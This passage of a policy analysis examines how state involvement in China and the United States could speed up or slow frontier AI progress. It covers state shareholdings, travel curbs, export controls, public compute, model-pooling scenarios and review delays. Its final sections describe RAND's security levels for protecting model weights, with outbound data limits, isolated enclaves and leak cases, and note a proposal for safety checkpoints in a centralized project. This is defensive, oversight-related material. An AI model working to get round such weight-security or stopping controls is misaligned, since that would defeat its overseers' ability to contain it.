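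DeepSeek does have state shareholders, however. In its first outside funding round, in June 2026, private investors invested through a partnership run by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and received no votes. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invested directly and received votes, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report that Reuters could not verify. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* puts the fund's contribution at about 1 billion of 51 billion yuan, which would buy about 0.25 percent of DeepSeek at the round's valuation. Liang controls about 84 percent, so the fund cannot outvote him, and there is no documented board seat or veto for the fund.

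State-owned companies joined DeepSeek's second round that autumn. Registry records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the new investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a single partnership. China Mobile and a company under Citic Securities each contributed about 7.7 percent of the partnership's money, giving each about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. Each stake is larger than a typical golden share, but a golden share's power comes from the rights attached to it, and the records don't show that these investors received any such rights.

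### Researchers, foreign deals, chips and contracts

The travel limits apply to frontier developers. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. By September the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, though several outlets have described the policy. Officials had earlier warned AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, officials reportedly feared that researchers would leak secrets, that American companies would acquire valuable technology, and that Washington might detain executives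 as bargaining chips.

Outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict sending technical staff abroad (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents. Chinese entrepreneurs founded Manus, but it had since moved to Singapore, so the order showed that Beijing would intervene in foreign deals even when the company had left China. Beijing then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. In late April, as part of a wider tightening on finance, the state planning agency and other departments gave instructions to Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

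The evidence on state-allocated compute is thinner. The Cairo Review points to a drive for state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, and to provisions in the latest five-year plan for leasing compute and managing it nationally. These could make private developers dependent on the state, but there is no public case of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot training a leading model on compute assigned by officials. The government has influenced which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

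Procurement has its best-documented cases among facial-recognition companies, which sold software to the police. DeepSeek's role as a military supplier is disputed.

| Instrument | Evidence at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot | Clearest case elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before public release | Officials tested Alibaba's and Moonshot's models | Baidu |
| Party committee | Alibaba has one; no known decision about a model | ByteDance |
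| Special management share | An Alibaba video and browser business | ByteDance |
| Travel approval | Alibaba and DeepSeek, from unnamed sources | State companies and nuclear scientists |
| Review of foreign deals | Instructions to Moonshot | Manus |
| State-allocated compute | None known; Alibaba told to avoid an Nvidia chip | None at a frontier developer |
| Procurement | Disputed for DeepSeek | Facial-recognition companies |

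### Why Beijing might not need to seize a developer

The Cairo Review article concludes that tools like these give Beijing less reason than Washington has to take over a company. Beijing can make a private developer act like a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". A takeover could also make the developers less useful, since they depend on young researchers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment. A state laboratory with plenty of chips could still fall behind if its best people left or spent their time reporting to officials.

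DeepSeek's recent history supports the worry about staff. CIW reports that the company raised money mainly to keep its researchers, after one important contributor left for Xiaomi and another for ByteDance. The travel limits can keep such people in China but don't stop them from moving to another company there.

The article names five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

1. A developer becomes indispensable and resists the state's guidance, especially on military or security work.
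2. A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
3. War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
4. An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China still relies on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
5. Developers escape control over their compute, through foreign clouds, offshore clusters or foreign owners.

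Even then, the article predicts tighter licensing, deeper party involvement and compulsory government access before any formal seizure. Several measures that followed its publication in June 2026 fit that forecast: the export draft, the wider travel limits and the state-owned companies in DeepSeek's second round. The fourth condition is the most likely to have been met already, by Anthropic's Mythos. But no public evidence ties the later measures to Mythos, and a government that simply wanted more control every year would have taken them too.

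### The view that the companies are already state instruments

Many American analysts think Chinese developers are already effectively nationalized. The legal argument is that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and that a company has no independent court in which it could realistically defeat a security order. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, sue, and win in one of two courts, but it is hard to imagine Moonshot doing the same with the People's Liberation Army.

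Some officials go further and say the cooperation is already happening. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, and that procurement records of the army and related bodies mentioned the company more than 150 times. The Cairo Review article, a year later, finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts this with the Anthropic engineers embedded at the NSA. The procurement records are consistent with both accounts, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a military contractor can offer a system built on its model without the company's help. The claim that DeepSeek helped willingly would need other evidence, which the official did not make public.

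There is also evidence that the companies have aims of their own. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI and instead want to spread AI through industry and public services. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang does want AGI and repeatedly told investors so in the weeks before the June round. A company that merely carried out the state's wishes would probably not pursue a different main goal.

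Companies also do things the government dislikes. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. If the suspicion was right, two of China's leading developers were sending Chinese users' data to an American company without state approval.

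I think calling China's AI companies "state instruments" overstates the evidence. Beijing could probably make any of them obey a specific order, and it has overridden their commercial interests on travel and foreign money, but it does not appear to set their research goals. The power to give orders may be all that matters to an American defence planner, but who chooses the research matters more for predicting how quickly Chinese models will improve.

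### What state contracts and state money did to earlier AI companies

The best research on Chinese state ties concerns facial recognition. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) examines whether working for the police led companies to produce more or less software for other customers. A police contract might divert engineers from commercial products, but it might also give the company data it could not get elsewhere.

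They collected public-security contracts and used each police agency's capacity to record surveillance video to estimate how much data the contract offered. Then they compared the change in companies' output after data-rich contracts with the change after data-scarce ones. As an invented example, suppose companies with data-rich contracts go from four new commercial programs a year to ten, and companies with data-scarce contracts go from four to seven. Both groups had the money and prestige of a government contract, so the first group's three extra programs are a rough measure of what the data added. The study itself used a *triple-differences* design, which adds a further comparison to remove trends that would have affected the companies anyway.

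Data-rich government contracts led companies to develop substantially more commercial software. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggests that the companies could use the same algorithm for government and commercial customers and so did not have to choose between them.

This finding transfers poorly to DeepSeek or Moonshot. Face-recognition developers need surveillance video, and the police have far more of it than any company. Language models learn largely from text and code that private developers can collect themselves, and Chan describes the Chinese developers as short of compute and capital. A state contract that paid for chips might help them, but through a different mechanism from the one in the study. The study also counted products, and a company can release many minor programs without improving a frontier model.

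State investment has had more mixed results. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds chose AI companies with weaker records than private funds did, but that those companies then grew faster. However, companies that start small can grow quickly in percentage terms without state help. Among companies with both kinds of investor, 71 percent received government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's brief *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. The researchers think private funds may have followed the government's lead. The brief says it is unclear whether the innovation justified the spending.

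DeepSeek does not fit that pattern. The national fund invested after the company was already world-famous, alongside private investors who needed no signal that it was promising. The fund supplied about 2 percent of the money in the round but got votes that much larger investors did not. It seems more likely that the fund was buying influence or information than rescuing a company the market had overlooked.

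Strong companies may not want the state as an investor. *Investing with the Government* (Li and Liu, 2023) describes a large field experiment in Chinese venture capital and private equity. The average firm disliked investors with government ties, mainly because of political interference in decisions, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. These firms were fund managers choosing whose money to accept, so the result applies to AI developers only by analogy. But it suggests that state money could drive away the most capable people even if it helps weaker companies grow.

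No study of comparable quality covers frontier developers. The travel limits and DeepSeek's state shareholders are too recent to evaluate, and there are too few leading companies for a triple-differences design to work well. Moonshot narrowed the American lead in July 2026, months after the travel limits began, but nobody knows what it would have achieved without them.

### How each government reads the other

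A government's safety measures can look to foreign observers like preparations for war. According to the Cairo Review article, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will override a company's values once AI becomes strategically important. Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board and the chief executives' comparisons of AI to nuclear arms strengthened the impression that American laboratories are part of a weapons project. American analysts see Chinese registration and party channels as proof that the state runs China's laboratories.

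Each side can easily misread the other because one measure can serve two purposes. Officials can use the NSA's pre-release tests to protect American networks, but an observer in Beijing would reasonably suspect that the agency also wants early access to a weapon, particularly after its reported use of Mythos on Chinese networks. Similarly, China now requires AI engineers to get the kind of travel approval it has long required of nuclear scientists. The rule may be meant to prevent poaching, but it also suggests to Americans that Beijing sees AI research as similar to nuclear science.

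Each side's suspicion is therefore partly justified, which makes it harder to dispel. The Cairo Review article recommends shared rules on notifying the other side before releasing high-risk models, and questions whether the United States should keep its evaluations classified. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international body that could include China, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear programmes. Either idea would give a government something to check besides its rival's motives. But neither government is likely to reveal what its spies can do with a model, which is what the other side worries about most.

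### Two changes to China's export list

The two countries are locked in a cycle only if each also tightens its own controls because of what it sees in the other. China's export list is one way to test this, since Beijing changed it after an American move in 2020 and proposed changing it again in 2026.

In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later, on 28 August, China added algorithms of the kind that choose TikTok's videos to its list of restricted exports, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to include them in a sale. The state news agency quoted a trade expert who said that ByteDance should study the new list and consider suspending its negotiations. The timing, the choice of technology and the official publicity suggest that China was responding to American pressure on a Chinese company. This shows that Beijing will use the list against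 another country in a dispute, but not that it will supervise Chinese developers more tightly because Washington supervises American ones.

The second case looks more like the proposed cycle. Four months after the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic, China drafted its own controls on AI exports. Its commerce ministry cited misuse by hostile groups and the danger of AI that writes malicious code, which were similar to Washington's reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of the competition with the United States.

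But nothing published shows that the June letter caused the October draft, so for now the two measures are better described as parallel. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. The ministry would probably say that even if the draft were a response to the letter, but the draft's contents give its account some support. Seventeen of the 40 technologies concern solar power or biomedicine, which have nothing to do with Anthropic. The draft also lets foreigners keep using Chinese models on the developer's own machines, which is the kind of access the American letter restricted.

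China's responses to American chip controls are much better documented. Chan says the controls led Chinese policymakers to prioritize self-sufficiency in semiconductors. But those controls, like the TikTok order, were restrictions on China. Kimi K3 prompted proposals in Congress to restrict Chinese models, but no new controls on American developers. So there is good evidence that each government retaliates when the other targets its companies, but very little so far that either supervises its own developers more closely because the other does.

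## The case that state involvement speeds up frontier progress

Governments that restrict AI companies can also give them money, electricity, customers and data. This help speeds up a developer most when it supplies what the developer lacks. A company that has its chips but faces a two-year wait for a grid connection gains a great deal if the government shortens the wait, and almost nothing from a research grant.

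Different kinds of help are easier to compare when converted into time. The compute used to train the leading models has recently grown about fivefold a year. If some form of help multiplies a developer's compute by *k*, and growth then continues at the old rate, the developer reaches every later level of compute ln *k* / ln 5 years earlier. Doubling its compute therefore gives it a one-time gain, or level shift, of about five months.

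### Public money beside private money

By the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of it pays for chips and data centres, which the companies use themselves or rent to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government put $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, less than half a percent of the four companies' planned spending. If it spent another $3.3 billion, all on compute, and compute rose in proportion to spending, each new level of compute would arrive about a day sooner.

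Even a government programme the size of Apollo would spend less than the companies already do. Epoch AI calculates that 0.8 percent of national income, NASA's share at its peak, would be about $244 billion a year today. The four companies plan to spend roughly three times that. Adding an Apollo-sized budget would raise the total by a third and speed up progress by about two months, but only if chipmakers could supply a third more chips. Otherwise the government would mostly push up the price of chips the companies would have bought anyway.

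The companies do have less spare cash than they used to. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the four spent $496.7 billion on capital investment and took in $498 billion from their operations. A year earlier they had $144.3 billion left over. Bank of America estimates that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the companies would otherwise cut spending by that much, a government that covered the gap would bring compute forward by about five weeks. But private lenders may well cover it, since the four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

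### Power, permits and federal land

The shortage of electricity is more serious than the shortage of money. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and found that the time it takes to get power matters most, ahead of energy prices and tax breaks. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, about 3 percent, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. xAI built its Colossus cluster in a little over four months, but Epoch AI notes that power plants above 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build.

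The federal government controls only part of this process. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Because the government both owns this land and reviews projects on it, it can remove two sources of delay. But most data centres are on private land, where the county decides the zoning, the state usually issues the air permit for gas turbines, and a utility arranges the grid connection.

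The federal government has more power over the grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write rules for connecting users that draw more than 20 megawatts to the transmission network. He can also order old power stations to stay open, as he did in May 2025 with a 1.4-gigawatt coal plant in Michigan that was about to close. Epoch AI suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to put a national AI project's orders for generating equipment ahead of everyone else's. That would speed up the project, but other buyers would have to wait longer for turbines.

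If such measures brought every new data centre online six months early, compute would reach any given level six months sooner. If they did so for only a fifth of new capacity, the gain would be about seven weeks. The federal government has not yet shown that it can achieve either. Still, government help could matter most in supplying electricity, because developers are short of it and cannot quickly buy more.

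### Guaranteed purchases

A government can also promise to buy something before it is produced, so that the producer can borrow against the promise. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the Pentagon signed a ten-year agreement to buy output from the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California and also took a large ownership stake.

An AI developer might need the same assurance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that, because returns are uncertain, investors will expand in steps, checking what each generation earns before they pay for the next. Bigger clusters also take longer to build, so each step takes longer than the one before. If the government agreed to rent a large cluster for ten years, its owner could start building before earlier models had proved profitable.

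Developers had little need for such a promise in 2026. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud revenue was up 39 percent from a year earlier and Microsoft's Azure revenue was up 48 percent. Federal purchases are tiny by comparison. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to government agencies for a dollar, and the Pentagon's four contracts that summer were together capped at about 0.1 percent of what the four cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. A guarantee would matter much more in a slump, when it could keep construction going after private investors had pulled back.

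### Government laboratories and the Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The department is to connect the supercomputers, datasets and automated labs at its 17 national laboratories, then use them to train scientific models and have AI agents test hypotheses. The order gave the department 270 days to show the system working on at least one problem.

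The resources were modest at first. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investment, about what the four cloud companies spend in four hours. It also signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One planned machine, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is large for a public laboratory, but it would provide only about 1 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's sketch of a national project.

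The laboratories' data may be more useful to developers than the laboratories' computers. It includes decades of results from fusion experiments and measurements of nuclear materials. Like the police video that helped Chinese facial-recognition companies, this data is hard for a company to collect itself. Automated laboratories could also test a model's predictions in real experiments, and developers could train on the results. Training on such data might make AI much better at physics or chemistry but barely change its score on a general index such as the ECI.

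### Protection from regulation

A sympathetic president can also shield developers from rules. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' federal funding, though it could not cancel the laws itself. Such protection saves developers little time as long as state laws mostly require disclosure.

Protection from regulation matters more when it blocks rules that do not yet exist. If Washington would otherwise have adopted a review as slow as the one that held up Baidu's ERNIE Bot, ruling out licensing keeps the public frontier six months further ahead. But developers cannot rely on that protection, as the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed. The president also has little say over county boards, which can refuse data centres that local people don't want.

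### What earlier public research achieved

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development paid companies and universities to work on radar, penicillin and other military needs, under more than 2,200 contracts. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention the office funded and found that clusters of inventors and high-tech companies grew in the places and technologies it had supported. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The clusters seem to have kept growing because inventors benefit from working near one another.

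Private investors have already paid for a frontier AI cluster around San Francisco, so federal money would add to an existing cluster. A cluster can also grow by attracting inventors from elsewhere, so its growth does not measure how much faster the whole field moved. The study suggests that a public programme could create a new centre of AI research, perhaps around Oak Ridge, but the benefits would take decades to appear and would do little for models released in 2028.

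*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether government research money replaces private money or attracts more of it. The study covers 26 industries in the OECD's mostly rich member countries over 23 years, and French companies from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead, because officials may fund industries that are about to grow anyway, so the study uses only the changes in funding that national defence budgets would predict. When a war or a new president raises the defence budget, aerospace gets much more of the increase than textiles does, whatever either industry's prospects.

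One study found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies in that industry spent about 5 percent more of their own money on research. In American aerospace in 2002, $3.0 billion of defence research led to about $1.9 billion of extra private research, or 64 cents per public dollar.

The percentages do not apply to AI, because they come from industries where the government paid for a large share of the research. A 10 percent increase in Washington's $3.3 billion would be $330 million, while a 5 percent increase in the $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 would be more than $5 billion. Each added public dollar would have to attract about $17 of private money, which is not believable.

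The study's explanations for the effect also fit AI badly. Public money can help by paying for a laboratory that companies then use for private work, by spreading knowledge, or by funding companies that cannot borrow. The leading AI developers already have laboratories and can raise money. Moretti and colleagues add that public money displaces private research when the supply of inputs such as specialized engineers cannot grow. Frontier AI is closer to this case, because a government project would compete for the same few researchers and chips. Moretti and colleagues also found that government research money in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad, so part of any American acceleration might reach China.

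The space race is the closest of the three cases to a national AI project. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) tried to separate the effect of this money from NASA's tendency to choose companies that were already good. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to work out what a space programme needed, then used American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already specialized in it. They compared these counties and industries with others from 1947 to 1992.

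The American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) reports that the companies that benefited grew by some 35 to 50 percent without becoming much more productive. Neighbouring industries did not benefit, and each dollar of spending raised output by only about 30 cents. That estimate was $1.60 in the 2023 version of the paper, so it is clearly sensitive to method, but Kantor and Whalley found no local technological spillovers in either version.

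For someone who wants frontier AI sooner, whether the programme reached its goal matters more than its economic return. Whalley says that people should judge it by how much they value getting to the Moon. It worked by that standard, since the United States did not have the technology for a landing in 1961 and landed astronauts in 1969. Kantor attributes this to NASA combining ideas that already existed and developing them faster. Training a much larger model by known methods is partly engineering of that kind. However, no company was trying to reach the Moon by itself in 1961, whereas several are already spending heavily to build more capable AI, so a government would have to add to an existing effort.

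### What pooled compute would gain

A national project could help more by concentrating chips than by paying for them. If three equal developers pooled their compute, the project would have three times as much as each had before. When compute grows fivefold a year, that equals ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years of growth, or about eight months. Epoch AI similarly estimates that consolidating American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much and bring scaling forward by about a year.

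Eight months of growth in compute produces less than eight months of progress, because better methods also contribute. If compute grows fivefold a year while the amount needed for a given capability falls sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Tripling compute then adds ln 3 / ln 30 = 0.32 years of progress, or just under four months. At 15 points a year on the ECI, this is a one-time gain of nearly five points, about the size of the initial jump from reasoning models. More compute might also help researchers find better methods by letting them run more experiments, which would make the gain larger.

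In its most ambitious scenario, Epoch AI estimates that a project with Apollo-sized spending for three years could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025 and around two years ahead of trend. No such project had begun by December 2026, so the date is no longer realistic, but the reason for the speedup still applies. The spending would be in line with what American companies were already on course to pay Nvidia, and most of the gain would come from using the country's chips to train one model.

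The scenario has the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips working on a single training run for 100 days. Companies now use many of their chips to answer customers' requests, and those customers would have to accept worse service or none. If the project left those chips to serve customers, it would have fewer for training.

The run would also need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch AI thinks the power is obtainable, because energy companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. It worries more about steps that take time no matter how many chips are available. Before a very large run, engineers do a series of smaller ones to find faults, using what they learn from each in the next.

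### What a merger would cost in time

Work may slow while three companies combine their staff, software and data centres. If progress stopped completely for a few months, the time saved by tripling compute would shrink by the same number of months.

| Months of standstill | Net gain if only compute matters | Net gain if methods also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 1 month |
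| 6 | 2 months | 2 months lost |
| 12 | 4 months lost | 8 months lost |

Merging Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is unlikely to stop their work completely. Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and announced Gemini that December. But those laboratories already had the same owner, and their staff did not need security clearances. Merging three separate companies would also require settling who owned what.

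A gradual merger could avoid the standstill. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot project, invest more if it goes well, and bring in the remaining projects later. The companies could keep training in the meantime, but the full gain from pooling would come only once all the projects had joined. Belfield thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

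Pooling would also reduce duplicated effort. Suppose each of three developers finds ten useful improvements a year, and six of the ten are the same at all three. Together they know eighteen different improvements, but each can use only ten. A merged project could use all eighteen and stop paying three teams to discover the same six. This would be a lasting increase in the rate of progress, worth more over time than the extra chips. The real saving is probably smaller, because good ideas already spread between companies when researchers change jobs and publish papers.

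However, a monopoly has less reason to hurry. Developers now rush to release models partly because a competitor might do so first. Three companies can also try three different methods, while a single project might put nearly all its resources into one that works poorly. If the loss of competition slowed progress from 15 ECI points a year to 12, the project would lose its five-point gain in about 19 months. After that, the frontier would be less advanced than if the companies had stayed separate.

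Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the net result of these effects on speed is unclear. It adds that China might centralize in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A larger lead could also let the United States slow down later, when models become dangerous, although a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find that politically hard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes making it easier to stop by requiring a safety case at formal checkpoints and a board's approval before each new model. These requirements would deliberately use up some of the time the project had gained.

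Pooling chips would give a national project a head start of four to eight months. Whether it would be faster in the long run depends mostly on whether sharing methods would speed progress more than the loss of competition would slow it. No government has merged frontier developers, so neither effect has been measured directly.

### Whether rivalry or commercial demand drives the spending

Rivalry with China could speed up AI even without a national project, if it made private companies invest more. But the spending in 2026 looks mainly commercial. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses, driven by demand for AI. Investors judged the spending by its effect on cash, and Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent when it reported spending $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter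 (Finance.ua, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*).

Reactions to Chinese models support the same conclusion. If investors thought rivalry drove spending, a Chinese success should have raised expected demand for American chips. Instead, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. The four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 also fell slightly between July and October, after Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead. This is weaker evidence, because the July plans came out two weeks after Kimi K3's release and might already have included a response to it.

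Customer contracts would be better evidence than share prices of why companies are building data centres. If the reasons are commercial, private customers should have reserved most of the new capacity, and projects should go ahead when those customers sign. If the reason is rivalry between countries, governments should be reserving a large share, or guaranteeing loans for data centres that no private customer has asked for. Board minutes would help if they showed that directors approved a cluster because China was building one, even though management expected it to lose money. Fear of another American company would not be evidence of rivalry between countries, though it can produce the same haste.

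A fall in demand would be the best test of whether rivalry with China sustains AI spending. Spending that depends on customers should drop within a few quarters of a fall in cloud sales. If it stayed high because the US government provided purchases or cheap loans, and officials justified them by pointing to China, the difference would be due to rivalry.

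## The case that state involvement slows frontier progress

Governments could also slow developers down through milder forms of oversight that stop short of a merger or seizure. Officials can delay a release, demand security measures that hinder researchers, exclude some researchers altogether, or reduce the sales that pay for the next model.

The best public score has been rising by about 15 index points a year. At that rate, a 30-day review of every new model would keep the public frontier about 1.2 points lower than it would otherwise be, and a 60-day review about 2.5 points lower. As long as developers can train the next model during the review, the shortfall would not grow and the internal frontier would not change. Given the uncertainty in the index, even a 60-day delay would be hard to see in the data.

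Security rules that made research 10 percent slower would set back progress more than a 60-day review if they lasted longer than 20 months. They would take away 1.5 points for each year they lasted, on the internal frontier as well as the public one. Ten percent is not an extreme assumption. If a researcher needs nine days to try an idea and a security check adds another day, the work is 10 percent slower, unless the researcher has something else to do in the meantime.

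### How a delay becomes a slower pace

A review can slow progress if it leaves the developer with less money for the next model. A delay alone barely reduces that money, because if every model comes out two months late, each is also replaced two months late and stays on sale for as long as before. But foreign competitors may not have to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If an American company can charge high prices only until a cheap open-weight model catches up, a 60-day review takes away about half of that time. The real loss would be smaller, because Chinese developers who learn from American models' answers would also have to wait for those models to be released.

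If the lost income reduced the yearly growth of training compute from fivefold to fourfold, while the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year instead of 30-fold. The pace would then fall from 15 points a year to about 14 (15 × ln 24 / ln 30).

| Measure | Points lost after 1 year | After 3 years | Internal frontier affected? |
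|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.2 | 1.2 | No |
| 60-day review | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Research 10 percent slower | 1.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Compute growing fourfold, not fivefold | 1.0 | 3.0 | Yes |

Developers also learn what to fix from their customers' failed requests. A review delays this information by two months but doesn't reduce the amount, so it sets progress back once without slowing its rate, unless the developer needs the information before it can train the next model. A limited release to a few thousand customers during the review would supply much of this information.

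The R Street Institute argues that oversight can also do harm more slowly, as regulators come to protect the companies they regulate. In the late 1970s, President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it. The institute also says the Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. A government with a similar share in an AI company might slow research by protecting local jobs in the same way. The reviews now before Congress carry less of this risk because they would apply to only a few of the most capable models. The risk would be greater if companies needed a licence to train models, since a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a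 new one.

### What it takes to keep weights from a foreign state

The cost of security depends on which attackers it has to stop. RAND (2024), a research organization, interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels for model weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
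| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed most about the costly measures in the last two. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND says SL4 requires significantly more compromises on productivity than the levels below it, and that nobody could achieve SL5 in mid-2024.

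Hardware limits on outgoing data show why it is hard to estimate how much security measures slow AI work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days, which gives guards time to notice. That rate is plenty for a research team reading text but far too low for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful with almost no downside, while others thought they would badly disrupt legitimate work.

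Leading developers had not reached the highest security levels by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard, which covered attacks by criminals and insiders and broad state hacking campaigns, but not a state using novel methods against the company. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that could plausibly withstand an attack by a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its network has no connection to the outside world. The most sensitive weights stay in enclaves, each inside a single facility, and no program runs there until staff have tested and signed it. Nobody works alone in the protected areas. Large data transfers between enclaves use encrypted disks.

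The single-facility rule could be especially damaging to progress, because Thiergart and colleagues say it might make training across several sites impossible. A developer that had to train on half as many chips would lose ln 2 / ln 30 = 0.2 years, or about two and a half months of progress, which is three points. That loss would occur once, whereas the checks on code and people would slow research for as long as they applied. The design limits this slowdown by letting AI models run research experiments outside the enclaves. It is also intended mainly for a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research. Such a laboratory would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so isolation would sacrifice less revenue.

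No one has published a measurement of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a frontier developer. The 10 percent in the table could be too low, especially in the first year, or too high once engineers have built good tools for working inside an enclave.

### What spies have taken so far

The public evidence of espionage concerns trade secrets more than model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. People with authorized access leaked those weights, and no foreign agency is known to have been involved.

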